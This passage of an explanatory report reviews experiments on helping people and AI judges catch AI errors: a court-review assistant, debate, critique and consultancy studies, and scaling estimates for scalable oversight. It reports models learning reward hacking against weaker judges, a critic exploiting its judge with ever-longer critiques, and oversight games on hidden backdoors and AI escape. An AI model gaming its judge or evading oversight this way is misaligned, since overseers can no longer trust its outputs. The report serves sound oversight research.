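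Their assistant uses GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. Software then discards any that don't appear in the file. After this check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers tested the assistant in a controlled study with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomized access to the assistant. Students with it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, so they made a little over half as many errors. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement.

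| What the defect should lead to | Cases with the defect | Found without AI | Found with AI | Sound cases wrongly faulted without AI | Sound cases wrongly faulted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| A correction by the company | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

Students with the assistant found more defects in all three categories, and in two of them they also wrongly faulted fewer sound cases. But the numbers of defects are small. In the first row, students with the assistant found one more case out of 11.

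Most of the benefit came from the assistant's own accuracy. It judged about 93% of requirements correctly on its own, and students using it did only about one percentage point better, a difference that could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they followed some that unaided students had avoided. These results imply that students also rejected some correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 requirements, the assistant would get about 73 wrong and students using it about 63. If students caught most of the 73 errors, at most 36 remained, so at least 27 of the 63 were errors the students introduced.

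Court staff might benefit less than the students because they know the work better, or more because they have less time. The unaided students also had a checklist that court staff don't normally use, which probably made them a stronger comparison group. A four-hour session can't show whether people check less carefully after months with a tool that is usually right. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

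### Why the same kind of help can work in one place and fail in another

The court assistant helped reviewers even though it showed them a verdict, so withholding the verdict can't fully explain good results. How often the AI is right on the items people see also matters. In the DeepMind experiment, raters scored about 7 points higher with the AI's reasons and verdict than with quotations alone when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those figures held for other sentences, showing the reasons and verdict would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time. DeepMind's AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences passed to people, because routing had selected the ones that were hard for it.

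That calculation applies only when the rater's answer is final and there is no option to use the AI alone. If the AI is right 93% of the time, a rater who mostly copies it will look accurate but add almost nothing. Routing makes a high catch rate more valuable, so it favours help that doesn't push raters towards the AI's answer.

An AI's help also reduces errors more when reviewers can check the evidence faster than they could find it themselves. If the court assistant gives the date of the last payment, a student can click through to the highlighted line and compare it with the date in the complaint. The assistant cut errors by about half or more on three requirements that required searching many pages for a date, a balance or an address. It cut them by only 5% when students had to compare the amounts in two documents, a much shorter search.

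Quotations from the web are harder to judge than quotations from a court file, which has a fixed number of pages and mostly has to meet requirements about what those pages contain. DeepMind's software guaranteed that each quotation came from the page it cited, but the page could be unreliable, and the AI might have overlooked a better source that contradicted it. Candidate answers come with a rationale but often with nothing outside it to check. Similar written rationales in the Harvard experiment made evaluators agree more without improving their decisions. When a transcript may contain deception, a reviewer has to interpret the assistant's behaviour, and a single highlighted line may not be enough to show whether it was deceptive.

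People can correct a model only where they don't share its mistakes. If raters' errors were independent of Sonnet's, raters would have been right on about 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, the same as on all items. Unaided raters were right on only 36.7% of them, because many items were hard for both. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on 20.6%, which lowers the highest accuracy that perfect routing could reach from 78.0% to about 72%. In the DeepMind experiment, unaided raters did only about 10 points worse on uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This partly explains why routing worked there, though true-or-false questions also make it easier to be right by luck.

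A company choosing a second rater should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it isn't the most accurate available. On Shi's test questions, unaided raters and Gemini were about equally accurate. But perfect routing between Sonnet and the raters would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions.

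## Judging an AI that knows more than the reviewer: critiques and debate

The law students who used the court assistant could click on a highlighted line to check whether the AI had read a date correctly. Many reviewers can't check an AI's work this way. If an AI produces a long proof or legal opinion that the reviewer could not have written or tested herself, she will catch an error only if the review procedure brings it to her attention. Scalable oversight methods try to do this, usually by having an AI produce evidence against an AI's answer. The share of errors caught then depends on how often the procedure exposes the flaw and how often the reviewer recognises it.

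### Critique, consultancy and debate

In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the reviewer may be able to question the model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the reviewer, called the judge, decides which is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so the model with the true answer should have the advantage.

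A question from an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), *Confirmation Bias*, shows how the methods differ. The task is to choose which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in one word, *klaku* in sentence A and *krixa* in sentence B. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), includes the argument that GPT-4 wrote as a consultant. GPT-4 chose A on the grounds that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". After reading this, a judge who knows no Lojban has seen a clear argument for A and none against it.

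A critic reading the same argument might object that GPT-4 gave no source for either translation. In a debate, an opponent would have to defend B, perhaps by arguing that "cry" can also mean "cry out". The model defending A could reply that people at funerals usually weep. The judge still wouldn't know Lojban, but she would know that the answer depends on two words, which she could look up. If the models disagreed instead about a point of grammar that she couldn't look up, she would have to decide which of them to believe.

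### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

In 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites CriticGPT and a 2022 experiment on summaries as evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws. The paper adds that critics sometimes invent problems, so a critique can raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate. In the 2022 experiment, larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise.

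*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of debate experiments from 2022 to 2024. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped human judges.

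Those successes came in conditions that favoured debate. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen, so some of the benefit came from giving the judge more evidence, not from better checking. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 without hidden texts, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The consultants in these experiments also had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. An AI in ordinary use is right far more often, so it is much harder to do better than simply believing it. Researchers therefore also compare debate with open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses.

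### When judges know that the AI is usually right

In an encouraging early result, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. They suggested that people had done well by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues re-examined 399 of the attempts at factual questions and found little sign of this. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Many of them had probably answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

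The message counts don't prove this, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they had little knowledge to use. But if the explanation is right, the benefit will disappear as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and a model gets 75% right whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest, she scores 82.5%. A better model might correctly answer every question she knows and still get 75% of the rest right. It would score 82.5% alone, so she would add nothing. With either model, she catches none of the errors on questions she can't answer.

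Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of them.

| | AI alone | Judges with the AI | Judges with the AI and extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 people chatting with GPT-3.5 | 75% | 69% | 73% (arguments for both answers) |
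| 106 people researching GPT-4's answers online | 75% | 74% | 73% (suggested research questions) |

In the chat experiment, each person answered four questions and spent about seven minutes on each. *Confirmation bias* gives enough detail to estimate how well they reviewed the chatbot's answers. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the chatbot was right, a false override rate of about 18%. Because the chatbot was wrong a quarter of the time, review would have helped only if the catch rate were more than three times the false override rate. The catch rate was only about twice as high, so people would have been right more often if they had always copied the chatbot.

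Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well the judges caught the chatbot's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in 12 others the judges were lucky, clicked the wrong option by mistake or used outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the chatbot's errors, the judges drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that gave a consistent but false account.

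Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. They shifted less towards the chatbot's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the overall gain in accuracy, from 69% to 73%, could be due to chance. Still, the result is the best sign in these experiments that reading arguments for both answers helps people catch errors.

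The research experiment gave judges far more time. Freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and were paid $17.50 per question. For each question they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and argument, stated their confidence again, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

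The participants together did roughly 1,700 hours of research, and on average scored no better than someone who approved all of GPT-4's answers unread. The research questions GPT-4 suggested made no significant difference overall. They seemed to lower scores in the first of two groups of recruits (72% with them, 74% without), but not in the second, whose members earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Experts who reviewed the cases where GPT-4 was wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. With the suggestions, people moved towards GPT-4's answer just as much when it was wrong, and less when it was right.

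Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer about evidence law explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

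A judge who looks for errors in an argument and finds none can reasonably become a little more confident in it. Suppose she thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and the argument for it makes six claims, exactly one of which is false if the answer is wrong. If she checks one claim at random and it holds up, she should be about 78% confident. But when the answer is wrong, she will find the false claim one time in six and reject the answer, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 65%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they were counting each confirmed detail as support for the whole argument.

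A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. These results suggest that seeing the AI's answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be confident.

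These were simple methods tested with lay judges and older models, and Recchia and colleagues say that little can be inferred from their results about stronger methods, such as longer debates. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

### Human judges who changed their minds after a debate

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a better result for debate. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, the true statement about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was that it limited an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of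 up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, but the percentages imply that only 92 were in the debate condition, so the number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, although people became more confident.

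This is reasonable evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes people good judges. With 92 people, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50%, the score expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

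Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question would help people answer a related one. After reading about supersonic policy, for example, some people answered a question about a crash in 2000. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy on the original question before the debate was 50.6%. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. But accuracy on the related question could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better than in the main condition, so the experiment can't establish whether the benefit carried over.

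When several judges' answers were combined by a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate in small groups added nothing. In a combined set of judgments made after debates, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An organisation could use these ratings to decide which judgments need another look, though people were that confident in only about 28% of their judgments.

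The experiment doesn't meet the challenge set by Recchia and colleagues, because its consultant had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned. Five commercial AI models chose the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. A participant who had asked one of those models would have done far better than the people who read debates.

Debate gave mixed results when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers first instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, debate significantly helped two of the five commercial models. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives the judge new information, and these models probably already knew most of the facts.

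### Critics that AI judges check, and critics they merely believe

Companies already rely on AI judges for much of the rating in AI training. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge score a stronger model's work. The stronger model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check every verdict against the known answers.

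Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before, although catching more errors usually means more false overrides. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

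In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding a critic seemed to make the judge do less of its own reasoning. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a company can measure whether the critic is better than the unaided judge and whether the judge tests its objections.

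Better verdicts in a test do not guarantee better training, because a model can learn during training to exploit its judge's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. When the model also had to debate a critic trained to convince the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

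The improvement depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training without such restrictions would usually teach the critic to exploit the judge.

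Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI models cooperate instead of debate. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the exact point on which they differed and could change their answers, and then a weaker AI judge decided. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the models debated from fixed positions.

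This gain came from the models settling the question between themselves, with little help from the judge. In the cases the researchers counted, one judge accepted the models' agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it rejected at most two wrong agreements. In human review, this would be called ratification. The more accurate model in each pair, answering alone, was right 64.6% of the time on average, so always trusting that model would have done slightly better than the procedure. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and this judge would almost certainly approve it.

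### How oversight fares as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. They used Elo ratings, the scoring system from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and the system has rating *H* at a particular task, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

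The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when the system is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points ahead.

A model's general ability need not translate equally into skill at overseeing and skill at escaping oversight. The researchers therefore had many models play both roles in four games and plotted their ratings in each role against a public measure of general ability. They then estimated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Four checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. With the best number of steps, and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

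| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other rates, but the judge contributes almost nothing, since picking a side at random would win half the time. More hopefully, stronger judges won more debates, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

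The estimates assume that skill at each game keeps rising linearly with general ability and that one check's failure doesn't affect the next. The models also role-played deception only because they were instructed to. *Confirmation bias* objects to the debate result because the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may have won more often because they already knew the answers rather than because they evaluated arguments better.

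Engels and colleagues tested only AI models as overseers, so no human data support the curves. Recchia's team and Carro's team ran experiments with people, but neither varied the difference in ability between judge and AI while keeping everything else the same. In Carro's experiment, judges who were less confident beforehand gained slightly more from debate. This might suggest that a larger difference in ability does no harm, but the result could be due to chance. People will plausibly find it harder to oversee more capable systems, but nobody has measured how quickly their success declines.

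### Claims a judge can check and opponents who find the flaw

A judge can catch errors beyond her own knowledge if the AI's claim breaks into parts she can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser whose AI reports that a schedule has no conflicts. She can't keep the whole schedule in mind, but she can compare one speaker's times with the records. If she chooses what to check at random, the AI can't steer her away from a conflict.

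Random checks are a slow way to find a rare flaw. If the schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one of them, an organiser who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the broken one. An opponent who has found it can tell her where to look, and then she needs only one check. If the opponent has missed it, the organiser's chance is still 5%.

More checks also give the reviewer more chances to make mistakes. If the organiser misreads one entry in 100 and rejects the schedule after any apparent conflict, she would reject a good schedule 39% of the time after 50 checks. Zhang and colleagues set out mathematically when many small checks are better than one large one, but they didn't test this on people. They cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

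When a judge changes an answer only after accepting an objection, the two rates depend on both the critic and the judge:

catch rate = chance the critic finds the error × chance the judge accepts a sound objection

false override rate = chance the critic objects to a right answer × chance the judge accepts a mistaken objection

Suppose the critic finds 60% of errors and the judge accepts 80% of sound objections, which gives a catch rate of 48%. The critic also objects to 20% of right answers, and the judge accepts 15% of those objections, for a false override rate of 3%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the judge corrects 24 errors and introduces about 29 per 1,000 answers. If she could check the objections well enough to accept only 5% of the mistaken ones, she would introduce about 10 errors, and the review would correct more errors than it introduced.

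Many important questions are harder to break into checkable parts than a conference schedule is. An objection to a research plan, for example, may be a matter of judgment, and a judge who can't check it can only decide whether to believe it. Elasky and colleagues hope debate can turn such questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they have tested it only on code and puzzles with known answers.
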